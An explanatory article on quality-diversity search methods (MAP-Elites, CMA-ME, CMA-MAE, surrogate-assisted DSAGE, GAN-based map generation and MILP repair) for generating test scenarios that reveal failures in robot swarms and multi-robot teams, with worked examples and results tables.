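# Quality-diversity generation of test environments and scenarios for multi-robot systems

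## Searching over test scenarios instead of robot controllers

Quality-diversity (QD) generation of test scenarios is a method for testing robot teams in simulation. A program runs the same team under many different conditions, makes small changes to the conditions that gave interesting results, and stores a varied collection of cases in which the team performs badly, or at least behaves strangely. The method comes from evolutionary computation, a branch of optimisation that copies and mutates candidate solutions.

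A multi-robot system is any group of robots that share a task or a workspace, such as warehouse vehicles that follow one central planner. A swarm is a decentralised group. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) defines it as one in which robots sense and communicate only locally, there is no central controller, and collective behaviour emerges from many encounters between robots and with their surroundings. Engineers program the individual robots rather than the collective behaviour and, as *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) describes, often work by trial and error until the group does what they want.

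### Failures that one robot cannot show

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, ran ten small e-puck robots that had to travel together towards an infrared beacon. A single e-puck could not do this because its sensor detected only whether the beacon was in view, not its direction. In the group, robots with a clear view of the beacon kept slightly further from their neighbours than shaded robots did, which made the whole group drift towards the beacon. This required at least five robots.

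Oddly, a partly broken robot did the group far more harm than a dead one. A robot that lost all power became an obstacle, and the group needed 387 seconds on average to get clear of it, compared with a notional 328 seconds if it had not slowed them at all. A robot whose motors had died while its infrared signals still worked held the group back for 879 seconds, because the others kept steering towards its signals. When two of the ten robots had this fault, the swarm broke down completely in four out of ten runs.

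Healthy robots can also block each other. Soma, Vardharajan and colleagues (2023), in *Congestion and Scalability in Robot Swarms*, simulated up to 150 robots that had to agree on the better of two sites in a 4 m by 4 m arena. One of their three methods, modelled on honey bees, recruits more and more robots to the better site. In large swarms, those robots stalled near the site, formed a barrier and could no longer share their opinions with the rest. With 150 robots, every run at the two shorter communication ranges failed to reach agreement. Some runs with only two robots also failed, and the best team sizes were roughly 20 to 60, so a tester who tried only one team size would have learned little about the others.

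Other experiments show similar thresholds. In *Single file motion of robot swarms* (2024), real robots circled a narrow lane, and above a certain density the jams grew sharply in length and duration. In *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023), a simulated swarm of 25 robots had to deliver items in order, so a single robot that could not deliver held up the later items. The swarm tolerated no robots with that fault, but up to three that could not communicate.

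Current practice covers such cases poorly. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points out that existing industrial and service-robot standards address the safety of individual robots and omit properties that arise in the swarm. Field trials and simulations are also incomplete, since each covers only one instance of a swarm's behaviour, as *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) notes. Standard test sets have the same weakness. *QD-MAPPER* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found new maps on which a route planner for robot teams ran out of time, even though others had reported that the planner solved 99% of a widely used benchmark.

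### Two searches with the same algorithms

Swarm research uses QD algorithms both to design robot controllers and to generate test scenarios. Most of the earlier work designs controllers. *Rapidly adapting robot swarms with Swarm Map-based Bayesian Optimisation* (2020), for example, varies the neural network that controls six foraging robots from one simulation to the next. The search runs for 20,000 generations of 500 controllers each, ten million evaluations in all, and produces a large map of different ways to forage.

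*Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) formulates testing as a search over environments and the behaviour of any other agents or people in them, while the robots execute a fixed policy. The robot team or algorithm whose controllers stay fixed is the system under test. The search can run this system and score the result without any knowledge of how it works inside, so the same tool fits a rule-based swarm, a route planner or a neural network.

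A study can be classified as a controller search or a test search by what the cells of its final collection contain. *QED* (2020) is a controller search because its collection holds controllers. It puts swarm robots into many randomly selected environments to make those controllers more varied. A controller search gives high scores to robots that work well, while a test search usually gives them to conditions in which the robots fail and does not itself fix those failures.

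### What a scenario contains

A scenario is one complete test condition: everything a simulator needs, apart from the controllers of the system under test, to run the team from start to finish. Depending on the system it can include:

- the map, with its walls, obstacles, gaps and floor slope
- starting positions and goals; *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), for example, has trials with clustered starts and trials with scattered ones
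- the number of robots
- faults such as dead motors or blind sensors, and also slow wear, which *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) counts among the most common causes of robot failure
- loss of communication, which the trials in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* imposed on the whole system for 0.5, 1 or 30 seconds
- partners, meaning people or other agents that work with the team and are not part of it
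- opponents, in games and pursuit tasks.

The researchers in that last swarm study chose their variants by hand. A search algorithm needs each variant as a list of numbers that it can change, written θ (theta) here. For a swarm in a simple arena, θ might hold the coordinates of each obstacle, the number of robots and the time when a motor fails. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) used two such lists, one for the objects on a table and one for the joystick movements of a simulated person, so that the search could find failures that depend on both.

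### Objective, measures and archive

The tester has to supply two kinds of function. The objective, f(θ), is the number the search tries to raise. In failure testing it usually measures how badly the system under test did, for instance the time it needed or the share of robots that never arrived. The right choice depends on how the system tends to fail. Qian and colleagues used computing time for planners that run out of time, and the share of robots reaching their goals for planners that deadlock.

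The measures, m₁(θ), m₂(θ) and so on, are features along which the scenarios should differ, such as obstacle count or team size. Much of the literature calls them behaviour descriptors or behaviour characteristics. A tester can compute some of them from the scenario alone, but must run it to measure others, such as the number of robots that stood still for more than ten seconds.

The archive divides the range of each measure into intervals, forming a grid of cells. Each cell stores its elite, the scenario with the highest objective found so far among those whose measure values fall in that cell. In failure testing, this is the scenario with the worst outcome for the robots. In one of their archives, Fontaine and Nikolaidis divided the distance between two objects into 25 intervals and the noise in a person's joystick input into 100, giving 2,500 cells.

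To grade a whole archive, researchers add up the objective values of its elites. The total is the QD score:

J = Σ f(θᵢ), summed over all occupied cells i

where θᵢ is the elite of cell i. An empty cell adds zero, so the objective must not take negative values. J rises when a scenario lands in an empty cell with a value above zero, and also when a worse failure replaces a milder one. The sum is still in use: *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026), which tests single-robot policies that turn images and instructions into movement, adds up the highest failure rate in each occupied cell, so that many near-copies of one bad environment cannot inflate the total.

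Ten cells at 0.1 give the same QD score J as one cell at 1.0, but the difference would matter to a tester. Papers therefore tend to report coverage, the share of cells that contain an elite, alongside the QD score. Both figures also depend on the choice of grid, and *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) proposes a score that needs no grid.

### MAP-Elites, with an invented example

The basic QD algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out in full. It begins with a batch of random scenarios, runs each one and places it in the cell that matches its measures. After that it repeats a short loop:

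1. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its elite.
2. Change the copy slightly.
3. Run the new scenario and compute its objective and measures.
4. Store it if its cell is empty or if its objective is higher than that of the present elite, which it then replaces. Otherwise discard it.

The loop ends when the simulation budget runs out. There are faster variants and methods to repair invalid maps, but most keep this loop.

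In this invented example, a swarm must pass through a gap in a wall. The archive has two measures, team size (1–15, 16–30 or 31–45 robots) and gap width (under 1 m, 1–2 m or over 2 m), which makes nine cells. The objective is the share of robots that fail to arrive, averaged over ten runs of the same scenario.

| Scenario | Robots | Gap | Share failing | Result | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
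| A | 20 | 1.5 m | 0.4 | fills the empty cell "16–30 robots, 1–2 m" | 0.4 |
| B | 24 | 1.2 m | 0.6 | same cell as A, higher value: replaces A | 0.6 |
| C | 34 | 1.3 m | 0.3 | fills the empty cell "31–45 robots, 1–2 m" | 0.9 |
| D | 22 | 1.4 m | 0.5 | same cell as B, lower value: rejected | 0.9 |

The algorithm drops scenario D and keeps C, even though D is a worse failure. D competes with B, which has similar measures and a higher objective, while C is the only known case with a large team. After four evaluations, the archive covers two of nine cells. The other seven are empty, which is not evidence that the swarm is safe there. According to Mouret and Clune, a cell may stay empty because no such solution exists or because the search has failed to find it.

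The tester controls both measures in this example, team size and gap width, and so could visit the nine cells in turn. Mouret and Clune acknowledge that exhaustive search will do, and MAP-Elites is unnecessary, where one can step directly through the space of measures. But the starting positions, the shape of the wall and the timing of any fault can all vary within a cell, so someone still has to find the combination with the worst outcome. Searching all cells together can help because a scenario from one cell can be a good starting point for another. If B jams because of how its robots are lined up, a copy of B with ten more robots may jam too. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which the joint search found better solutions in each cell than separate searches did. The gain might be small for nine cells, and it matters more with 2,500.

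Real robots behave less tidily at a gap than the example suggests. In *Swarmodroid 1.0*, Dmitriev, Rozenblit and colleagues (2023) sent 10 to 20 vibrating, self-propelled robots round a ring-shaped track with a bottleneck between 50 and 75 mm wide. A wider gap usually made the swarm less mobile, especially with 10 or 12 robots. They suggest that robots pass through a 50 mm gap one at a time, whereas a somewhat wider gap lets two arrive side by side and wedge. The swarm also often flowed better at the middle of three motor settings than at the fastest. A tester who tried only narrow gaps, assuming they were the hard ones, would have missed many of the jams.

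### How QD differs from other kinds of search

Random sampling is the obvious alternative, since it is simple and requires no assumptions about where the failures lie. However, sampling scenarios evenly can cover the measures very unevenly. Suppose a program places 20 robots independently and uniformly in a square arena, and the measure is the mean distance between robots. That mean averages 190 pairs, and long distances offset short ones, so nearly every sample comes out close to the expected value, about 0.52 of the side of the square. One way to halve the mean would be to start all 20 robots in the same quadrant, but the chance of this is 4 × (1/4)²⁰, or about one in 275 billion. Nikolaidis makes the same point about objects in a room, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis call the effect behaviour space distortion.

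MAP-Elites reaches such corners in small steps. A scenario with slightly tighter spacing than usual fills a new cell, stays there even if its objective value is poor, and can then become the parent of a tighter one. For a measure as simple as mean distance, a tester could get the same result by deliberately sampling clusters, but this is rarely possible for measures computed from the run itself.

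Single-objective optimisation looks for the one worst scenario, which is often trivial. Fontaine and Nikolaidis give the example of a person who steadily pushes the joystick the wrong way, which is easy to find but unlikely to happen. For a swarm that must pass through a gap, the equivalent would be a gap narrower than a robot. It is more useful to ask about limits, such as how much noise or how large a team the system can handle before it fails.

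Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared these methods on a robot arm that helps a simulated joystick user reach a bottle. The objective was completion time, with a cut-off at ten seconds. Each method ran 10,000 scenarios, and the figures are averages over five trials. CMA-ES is a strong single-objective optimiser.

| Measures | Random sampling | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two bottles; rationality of the user | 22.3% covered, QD score 3,464 | 24.8%, 4,540 | 62.8%, 10,128 |
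| Distance between two bottles; noise in the user's input | 48.4%, 7,782 | 38.9%, 7,422 | 63.0%, 11,216 |
| Distance to the nearest other bottle, with three bottles; noise in the user's input | 41.9%, 7,586 | 34.5%, 7,265 | 57.4%, 11,204 |

The QD score favours MAP-Elites largely because the algorithm is designed to maximise it. Comparing the other two columns is more informative. In two of the three settings, the optimiser covered less of the grid than blind sampling and had a lower QD score, because it kept returning to the same region of bad scenarios. These results come from one arm and one simulated person, so the size of MAP-Elites' advantage may not carry over to robot teams.

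Multi-objective optimisation also returns a set of solutions, but it selects them differently from QD. It keeps the best trade-offs between competing goals and drops any solution that another one matches or beats on every goal. If the goals in the invented gap example are a high share of failures and as few robots as possible, scenarios A, B and D all survive, because each increase in failures requires a few more robots. C is dropped because B fails more often with a smaller team. MAP-Elites kept B and C instead. A tester wants to know what happens at each team size rather than to minimise it, so team size should be a measure, not an objective.

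Novelty search ignores the objective and selects only for difference from earlier solutions. In the same example, it would not favour B over A merely because more robots fail in B. Mouret and Clune report that it can beat goal-driven search on deceptive problems, where the path to a good solution leads through poor ones, but that it performs poorly when the space of possible behaviours is very large. QD algorithms also seek variety, but they add competition within each cell.

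### Looking for failures and looking for surprises

Finding failures and finding unexpected group behaviour need different objectives. The objective for failures is fairly easy to choose, since a measure of team performance can be negated.

Unexpected behaviour has no such ready-made number. One candidate is the novelty score, which Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, describe as the average distance, in the space of measures, from a solution to its nearest neighbours. Here the measures have to describe what the group does, which team size and gap width do not. *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020) used the area covered by the largest connected subgroup and how often robots visited each part of the terrain. That study evolved controllers, but a tester could use the same measures. A scenario's novelty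 score falls when similar scenarios join the archive, so a program that uses novelty as an objective must keep recomputing it.

Another option is to keep task performance as the objective but search for scenarios that maximise it or match a chosen value. Fontaine and Nikolaidis mention both possibilities but leave them for later work. Comparing an archive of the easiest scenarios with one of the hardest would show in which cells the outcome depends mostly on details the measures leave out. It could also correct the common guess that a swarm failed because it had too few robots. *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2024) warns that people may assume this after a failed trial, and its simulations give evidence that the matter is less simple.

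The two aims can rank the same run very differently. If thirty robots reach the gap, circle in front of it for two minutes and then all pass through, the run scores zero when the objective is the share of missing robots, but its novelty could be the highest in the archive. In their experiments on the real track, Dmitriev and colleagues discarded recordings in which two groups collided and got stuck away from the bottleneck, or in which the whole swarm reversed direction, because neither was the jam they had set out to study. A tester looking for unexpected group behaviour would have kept those recordings.

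## How the search algorithms and scenario generators work

MAP-Elites changes its stored scenarios at random. When scenarios have many parameters, most of these changes bring no improvement. Randomly generated maps are also often unusable, for example because a wall cuts some robots off from their goals, and every scenario takes time to simulate. Nikolaidis describes a pipeline that addresses these three problems. Researchers, mostly at the University of Southern California, developed its main parts between 2019 and 2022 and tested them on mathematical functions and video games, not on robot teams.

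### One scenario from start to finish

In this invented example, a tester looks for floor plans on which a fleet of 20 warehouse robots misses its deliveries. The objective is the share of deliveries that arrive late or never. The measures are the number of shelf tiles and the share of time the robots spend waiting. One scenario passes through five steps:

1. **Sample.** The search algorithm draws 32 numbers close to those of an earlier scenario.
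2. **Build.** A neural network trained on real warehouse plans turns the 32 numbers into a grid of floor, shelf and packing-station tiles. On this plan, a row of shelves shuts three robots into a corner.
3. **Repair.** A solver looks for the cheapest change that lets every robot out, and moves one shelf by one tile.
4. **Simulate.** The fleet runs on the repaired plan ten times with its usual controllers. On average it misses 60% of its deliveries and waits 35% of the time. The plan has 140 shelf tiles.
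5. **Update.** The program finds the cell for 140 shelf tiles and 35% waiting, compares 0.6 with the value on record there, and keeps or discards the plan.

MAP-Elites uses the comparison in step 5 only to decide what to store. The algorithms that followed it also use the result to decide where to draw the next 32 numbers.

### CMA-ES

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is the single-objective optimiser that covered little of the archive in the robot-arm comparison. But it is very good at finding high-scoring solutions, and the newer QD algorithms use its sampling method.

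The algorithm keeps a centre m, which is one list of parameters, and a covariance matrix C, which describes the cloud of samples around that centre: how widely each parameter varies and which parameters vary together. Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. Draw a batch of candidates from the normal distribution N(m, C).
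2. Evaluate them and rank them by the objective.
3. Move m to a weighted average of the best ones.
4. Reshape C so that the next batch spreads further in the directions that produced good candidates.

Suppose a swarm jams at a gap only when the gap is narrow and the floor is steep. MAP-Elites mutates the two parameters independently, so about half of its mutated copies make one condition harder for the robots and the other easier. CMA-ES adapts its sampling distribution, so after a few batches most new samples make both conditions harder or both easier. It also tracks how the distribution's mean has moved, which speeds up the search much as momentum would. The algorithm restarts when the distribution becomes too small, or too narrow in one direction, to be useful.

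### CMA-ME ranks candidates by what they add

Left alone, CMA-ES converges on one bad scenario. CMA-ME, which Fontaine and colleagues introduced in the same paper, keeps the sampling and the updates but replaces the ranking. A candidate's rank depends on its archive improvement:

Δ = f(new) − f(elite)

The elite is the solution already in the candidate's cell; if that cell is empty, Δ is f(new). When the candidate enters the archive, the QD score rises by Δ, so a search that favors candidates with large Δ raises the QD score quickly.

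The original version makes one exception to this rule. Every candidate that fills an empty cell ranks above every candidate that improves an occupied one. Take a batch of three:

- P scores 0.95, but the elite in its cell already has 0.95.
- Q scores 0.9 in a cell where the elite has 0.5.
- R scores 0.1 in an empty cell.

CMA-ES would rank P first, but CMA-ME discards it. CMA-ME also favours exploration by ranking R ahead of Q, although Q adds 0.4 to the QD score and R adds only 0.1.

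Several of these searches, called emitters, take turns and share one archive. If nothing in an emitter's batch improves the archive, the emitter restarts from a randomly chosen elite.

Fontaine and colleagues compared the algorithms on two kinds of problem. One was the sphere function, which falls off smoothly from a single peak. Its two measures were the sum of the first half of the parameters and the sum of the second half. Random samples bunch in the middle of the measure space, as with the mean distance between robots, and the outer cells become harder to reach as the number of parameters grows. The other problem was to find varied strategies for the card game *Hearthstone*, each a small neural network with 104 weights. The table gives coverage and QD score.

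| Method | Sphere, 20 parameters | Sphere, 100 parameters | *Hearthstone* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 14.4%, 120,210 | 7.0%, 58,128 | 16.5%, 15,275 |
| MAP-Elites | 40.4%, 337,125 | 15.6%, 133,547 | 21.2%, 30,122 |
| CMA-ME (improvement ranking) | 59.5%, 501,514 | 20.9%, 190,230 | 28.9%, 63,396 |

On the sphere function, the researchers tried 101 mutation strengths for MAP-Elites and did not tune CMA-ME, which gave MAP-Elites an advantage. The best *Hearthstone* strategy from CMA-ME won 64.1% of its games, compared with 48.6% for MAP-Elites and 43.4% for CMA-ES. Searching for variety therefore also produced the strongest single strategy, possibly because CMA-ES settled early on aggressive play that wins a few games quickly.

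These results measure search efficiency, meaning how much of a grid each algorithm fills, and how well, on a fixed budget. Testers with slow simulations need that efficiency. But the sphere benchmark has no robots, and the *Hearthstone* experiment filled its archive with players, so it searched for controllers rather than scenarios. Neither result is evidence that a faster search would produce scenarios that matter to warehouse operators.

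### CMA-MAE and the slowly rising threshold

CMA-ME often leaves a promising region too early. In the warehouse example, the plan with 60% missed deliveries fills an empty cell and gets a Δ of 0.6. The next sample is a similar plan that lands in the same cell with 50% missed. Its Δ is −0.1, so CMA-ME discards it. If the rest of the batch does no better, the search moves away, even though a few more rounds nearby might have found a plan with 90% missed.

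Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, proposed CMA-MAE to prevent this. It gives each cell a threshold t, which starts at a minimum value and takes the place of the elite's objective:

Δ = f − t, and if f > t, then t becomes (1 − a)t + a·f

The learning rate a lies between 0 and 1. If t starts at 0 and a = 0.1, the first plan receives 0.6 and raises the threshold to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The second plan then receives 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44 and raises the threshold to 0.104. CMA-ME would have given the second plan −0.1, whereas the positive value here still favors sampling in that region.

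Repeated candidates with the same objective value f gradually use up a cell's credit. If the cell starts at t = 0, the credit left after k of them is (1 − a)ᵏ·f. With a = 0.1, about half is gone after seven candidates and nine tenths after 22. By then, a plan in a neighbouring cell earns more credit, unless the search finds a much worse failure in this one.

In the thresholded archive, the 50% plan overwrites the 60% plan, because its score of 0.5 is above the cell's threshold of 0.06. *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) points out that a program therefore has to store the best scenario of each cell separately. Without that separate record, a tester would lose some of the worst failures.

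When the learning rate a is 0, the threshold never moves and CMA-MAE behaves like CMA-ES, while at a = 1 it behaves essentially like CMA-ME. The exact value in between matters little. On the sphere problem, rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 gave coverage between 76% and 83%, while the two extremes gave 6% and 44%.

The threshold also helps when many failures have the same score, which Nikolaidis considers important for scenario generation. Suppose no delivery arrives before the time limit on any of a family of floor plans, so they all score 1.0. Once CMA-ME has filled their cells, it gets no further signal there and restarts repeatedly. In CMA-MAE, a cell with one earlier visit has a threshold of 0.1, so another of these floor plans still earns a credit of 0.9 there. After five visits, the credit is 0.59. The search therefore drifts towards cells it has seldom visited and moves from one kind of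 total failure to another.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested this directly with a plateau problem, whose objective is constant over a wide range. Their other problems included the sphere again, a jointed arm that had to reach as many positions as possible, and an image generator that had to produce pictures of one actor at different ages and hair lengths. The figures show coverage after 10,000 iterations.

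| Method | Sphere | Plateau | Jointed arm | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 50.8% | 47.1% | 74.1% | 19.4% |
| MAP-Elites (line) | 60.4% | 52.2% | 75.6% | 21.1% |
| CMA-ME | 42.8% | 34.5% | 75.9% | 19.6% |
| CMA-MAE | 83.3% | 79.3% | 79.2% | 25.1% |

MAP-Elites (line) is a variant that also mutates a solution along the line between two elites. In the arm problem, no algorithm can cover more than 80.24% of the cells, because the arm cannot reach the rest. All four algorithms come close to this limit, so the differences in their coverage mean little.

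CMA-ME clearly beat plain MAP-Elites on the sphere function in 2019 but now trails it, because the newer test used a coarser archive, with 100 by 100 cells instead of 500 by 500. In a coarse archive, each cell fills up sooner, and the improvement signal changes faster than CMA-ES can adapt. The robot-arm archives in the earlier comparison had only 2,500 cells, so CMA-ME may not beat MAP-Elites on grids of that size. CMA-MAE adjusts its learning rate to account for the number of cells. If the rate is a for one archive, then the rate for an archive with r times as many cells is 1 − (1 − a)ʳ. With a = 0.01 and four times as many cells, this gives 0.0394.

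The number of parameters is a harder limit for CMA-ME and CMA-MAE, because the covariance matrix has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries for n parameters. The warehouse plan's 32 parameters require 528 entries. An image task with 9,216 parameters would require about 42 million, so Fontaine and Nikolaidis left both algorithms out of it. Variants of CMA-MAE approximate the matrix with fewer numbers. According to Nikolaidis, they perform nearly as well in many domains and need far less computation, so they may be able to handle scenarios that list hundreds of obstacles.

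### Doing without the grid

Adding measures multiplies the number of cells. With ten intervals per measure, two measures make 100 cells and seven make ten million, most of which no search will ever visit. A program can fix the number of cells in advance, but each cell then becomes so large that small changes to a scenario rarely move it into another cell.

The approach in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, published in December 2025, drops the cells. Each solution i has an objective fᵢ and a point bᵢ in the space of measures. It "lights up" the area around that point, most strongly at the centre and less with distance, and the score adds up the light over the whole space. A bright lamp next to an equally bright one adds little. The accompanying algorithm, SQUAD, maximises an approximation of the score:

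Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) · exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / γ²)

The second sum runs over all pairs of solutions, and γ sets how far apart two of them must be to count as different. For example, if two floor plans each score 0.6 and have identical measures, the total is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, so the second plan adds nothing. If their measures are γ apart, the total is about 0.98, and it approaches 1.2 as the distance grows. SQUAD improves a whole set of solutions at once by following the gradient of this formula. A larger γ gives more variety and lower average quality.

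The baselines included versions of CMA-ME and CMA-MAE that also use gradients. On a mathematical test problem with four measures, these grid-based methods did slightly better than SQUAD. With 16 measures, SQUAD had the highest average QD score, but the gradient version of CMA-MAE varied so much between runs that its score was not significantly lower. SQUAD's clearest gain was on an image task with seven measures, where its QD score was 2,550 and the best baseline's was 390. On a task with five measures, SQUAD's solutions were better on average than those of the gradient version of CMA-MAE (83.4 against 74.8), but its coverage was slightly lower (5.68% against 5.85%).

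*Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that assigning each solution to exactly one grid cell can miss the continuous nature of behaviour. It is still unclear whether any of this helps with robot tests. SQUAD needs gradients, which describe how the objective and the measures respond to a tiny change in each parameter, and Nikolaidis notes that these are typically unavailable when agents interact with an environment. For example, a robot that just misses a shelf can have a completely different run from one that just hits it. One workaround is to take gradients from a learned predictor of the simulation, but these gradients inherit the predictor's errors.

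### Searching the inputs of a map generator

If the search freely sets each of the 896 tiles in a 16-by-56 map, nearly every result looks like noise. A generative model trained on human-made maps narrows the search. The map studies below use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks that both improve during training. The generator turns a short list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into a map, and the other network learns to distinguish generated maps from human-made ones. After training, the tester keeps only the generator, and the QD algorithm searches over latent vectors. Nikolaidis calls this latent space illumination.

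The standard demonstration is the game *Super Mario Bros.* In *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) used a generator that turns a latent vector of 32 numbers into a level of 16 by 56 tiles, each holding one of 17 objects. Besides helping to make levels realistic, the latent vector allows the search to use CMA-ME, which works only with continuous numbers and so cannot search over a list of tiles. For mazes, the search placed each wall directly, so the researchers had to use MAP-Elites.

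The generator does not produce varied levels on its own. When Bhatt and colleagues sampled latent vectors at random, the resulting levels hardly differed and filled a negligible part of the archive.

If the generator is trained on human examples, the search may be unable to find failures that require a layout unlike anything in the training set. The search can also push the latent vector so far outside its usual range that the output no longer resembles the examples. MAP-Elites drifted in this way in the largest image task that Fontaine and Nikolaidis tried, and a penalty for unusual inputs brought its total score below zero.

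### Repairing invalid maps

A generated map can look right but be unusable. Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2020), in *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, trained a GAN on 50 human-made levels of a simplified *Legend of Zelda*, in which the player must fetch a key and then reach a door. Only 24.3% of the levels the GAN generated were playable, and many had the wrong number of players, keys or doors.

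Letting the search generate maps freely and correcting them before simulation works better than making validity the objective. Nikolaidis argues against a validity objective because the tester usually wants the objective for something else, such as missed deliveries, and because the search would use much of its budget on invalid maps.

Zhang and colleagues do this with a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints and a linear cost in which some variables must be whole numbers. A standard solver finds the cheapest solution that meets every constraint. The constraints are as follows:

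- Each tile holds exactly one object. For every tile v and object type o, a variable oᵥ is 1 if the object is there and 0 if not, and the variables for one tile must add up to 1.
- The player can reach the key and the door.
- There is one player, one key and one door, walls surround the level, and enemies take up less than 60% of the available space.

Reachability is the difficult constraint to write as linear equations. The program models it as a flow of water. The player's tile is a source, the key and the door each drain one unit, and on every tile the inflow must equal the outflow plus whatever drains there. Nothing can flow out of a wall. If walls enclose the key, no flow satisfies the equations, and the solver has to change the map.

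The repair keeps changes small by minimizing a total penalty, which is 1 for moving an object by one tile and 10 for deleting it. In one unplayable level, the lowest-penalty repair swapped an enemy with the wall tile next to it. If the penalty had only counted changed tiles, the repair would have replaced the enemy with a wall, leaving the level with two enemies instead of three.

The researchers then generated 1,000 levels per method. "Unique" here leaves out repeated levels.

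| Method | Playable | Playable and unique |
|---|---|---|
| GAN alone | 24.3% | 12.9% |
| GAN with repair | 100% | 85.1% |
| Random tiles with repair | 100% | 100% |

The 100% in the second column follows from the method, since the solver returns only levels that meet the rules. The last row shows that random tiles with repair also gave valid levels and no duplicates, so the GAN is unnecessary if the tester needs only validity. The GAN contributes a style closer to that of human-made levels, but the gain in realism was small when measured by the shortest path from key to door. That path averaged 12.5 tiles in human-made levels, 8.6 with the GAN and 7.8 with random tiles. The human-made levels were also more varied than the GAN's, repaired or not.

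Repair was fast, at 0.13 seconds per *Zelda* level. *Pac-Man* levels, which had almost ten times as many variables, took 3.22 seconds. However, repair can waste some of the search's effort because it may turn different maps into the same one. For example, two levels that each lacked one boundary wall, in different places, became identical after repair.

The reachability constraint can be too weak for a robot team, because it guarantees only that at least one source can reach each target. If the robots are the sources and their goals the targets, the solver will accept a warehouse in which one robot can reach every goal and the other 19 are locked in. For a fleet with a shared destination, the tester could make the destination the source and every robot's starting tile a target. The method also assumes that agents move between neighbouring tiles. Zhang and colleagues say that games with complex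 movement physics would need rules of thumb, and the same presumably holds for a vehicle with a wide turning circle. *Guided Game Level Repair via Explainable AI* (2024) builds its repair program on a general constraint tool, so the same encoding can also generate levels from scratch.

### Predicting most simulations

Running the simulator still takes a lot of computation. DSAGE (deep surrogate assisted generation of environments) therefore replaces most simulations with predictions from a neural network, called a surrogate model. Bhatt and colleagues organised it as two loops.

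In the inner loop, a QD algorithm runs as usual, except that the surrogate model predicts each candidate's objective and measures. This fills a surrogate archive with scenarios that should be good and varied if the predictions are right. In the maze experiment, one pass of this loop ran for 10,000 iterations of 150 candidates each, which required 1.5 million predictions and no simulations.

In the outer loop, the program takes a sample of the surrogate archive and runs it in the actual simulator. It adds the results to the training data and to a second archive, which is the one the tester receives. Then it retrains the surrogate model, empties the surrogate archive and starts another inner loop.

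Each version of the model has different errors, so starting each surrogate archive empty tends to produce scenarios for different parts of the true archive. Nikolaidis reports that together these scenarios cover the true archive densely. Emptying the surrogate archive also removes elites that hold their cells only because an earlier model overrated them.

The surrogate model first predicts a map of how often the agent will visit each tile. A second network then uses this map and the layout to predict the objective and the measures. The map helps because it gives the agent's path length, which is the sum of the visits, while the layout alone gives little indication of it.

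Bhatt and colleagues tested two fixed agents. One was a maze solver trained by reinforcement learning, which sees only a small area around itself. The other was a planner that plays *Mario*. For mazes, the objective was 1 if a solution existed and 0 otherwise, and the measures were the number of walls and the average length of the agent's path. For *Mario*, the objective was the share of the level completed, and the measures were the numbers of sky tiles and jumps.

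MAP-Elites used its budget of 100,000 maze evaluations to reach a QD score of 10,481. DSAGE reached that score after about 33,900 evaluations and finished at 16,447. Since every solvable maze counts as 1, the QD score is the number of archive cells that contain a solvable maze, which is about 25% of the archive for MAP-Elites and 40% for DSAGE. In *Mario*, DSAGE needed about 2,460 evaluations to reach a fixed score, compared with 5,760 for CMA-ME.

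A surrogate model can also make the search perform worse. A basic version of DSAGE, which did not predict visits and simulated the entire surrogate archive each time, needed the full 10,000 evaluations to reach the same *Mario* score and did significantly worse than CMA-ME without any surrogate. The choice of scenarios to simulate explains much of the difference. The full version simulates one random elite from each block of neighbouring cells, 8 by 6 in the maze archive. This leaves enough budget for about 220 rounds of retraining, compared with six or seven otherwise.

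The individual predictions were poor throughout. After a complete maze run, only 0.06% of the scenarios in a new surrogate archive belonged in the exact cell that the model had predicted, and the average error was 54 cells. The method still works because the predictions are used only to choose which scenarios to simulate, and every scenario in the final archive has been simulated. Testers should therefore not report a failure that appears only in the surrogate archive.

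Some of the mazes exposed weaknesses in the agent. It had always reached the goal in the three hand-made mazes used to select it, but it got stuck in the top half of one generated maze with very few walls until time ran out. It did reach the goal in another that was full of dead ends. Finding such failures is better evidence for test generation than a QD score, although a maze on a 16 by 16 grid is very different from any environment a deployed robot would meet.

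The visit map contains no information about time, which would be a bigger limitation for a team than for a single agent. Even with a single agent, the map did little to improve predictions of how often *Mario* jumps, because jumps depend on the order of events. Ten robots that pass through a doorway one by one leave the same visit counts as ten that arrive together, as long as none get stuck. A predictor for a team would probably need to include when the robots arrive as well as where they go.

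Running fewer simulations does not always shorten the total run time. Maze runs that sampled the surrogate archive took around 30 hours, compared with four to five hours for those that did not. In *Mario*, runs took about 12 hours with this sampling and two to three without it. A single evaluation in these games lasted between a few seconds and a few minutes. The extra prediction and training are easier to justify with a detailed physics simulator, where each run of the fleet takes much longer.

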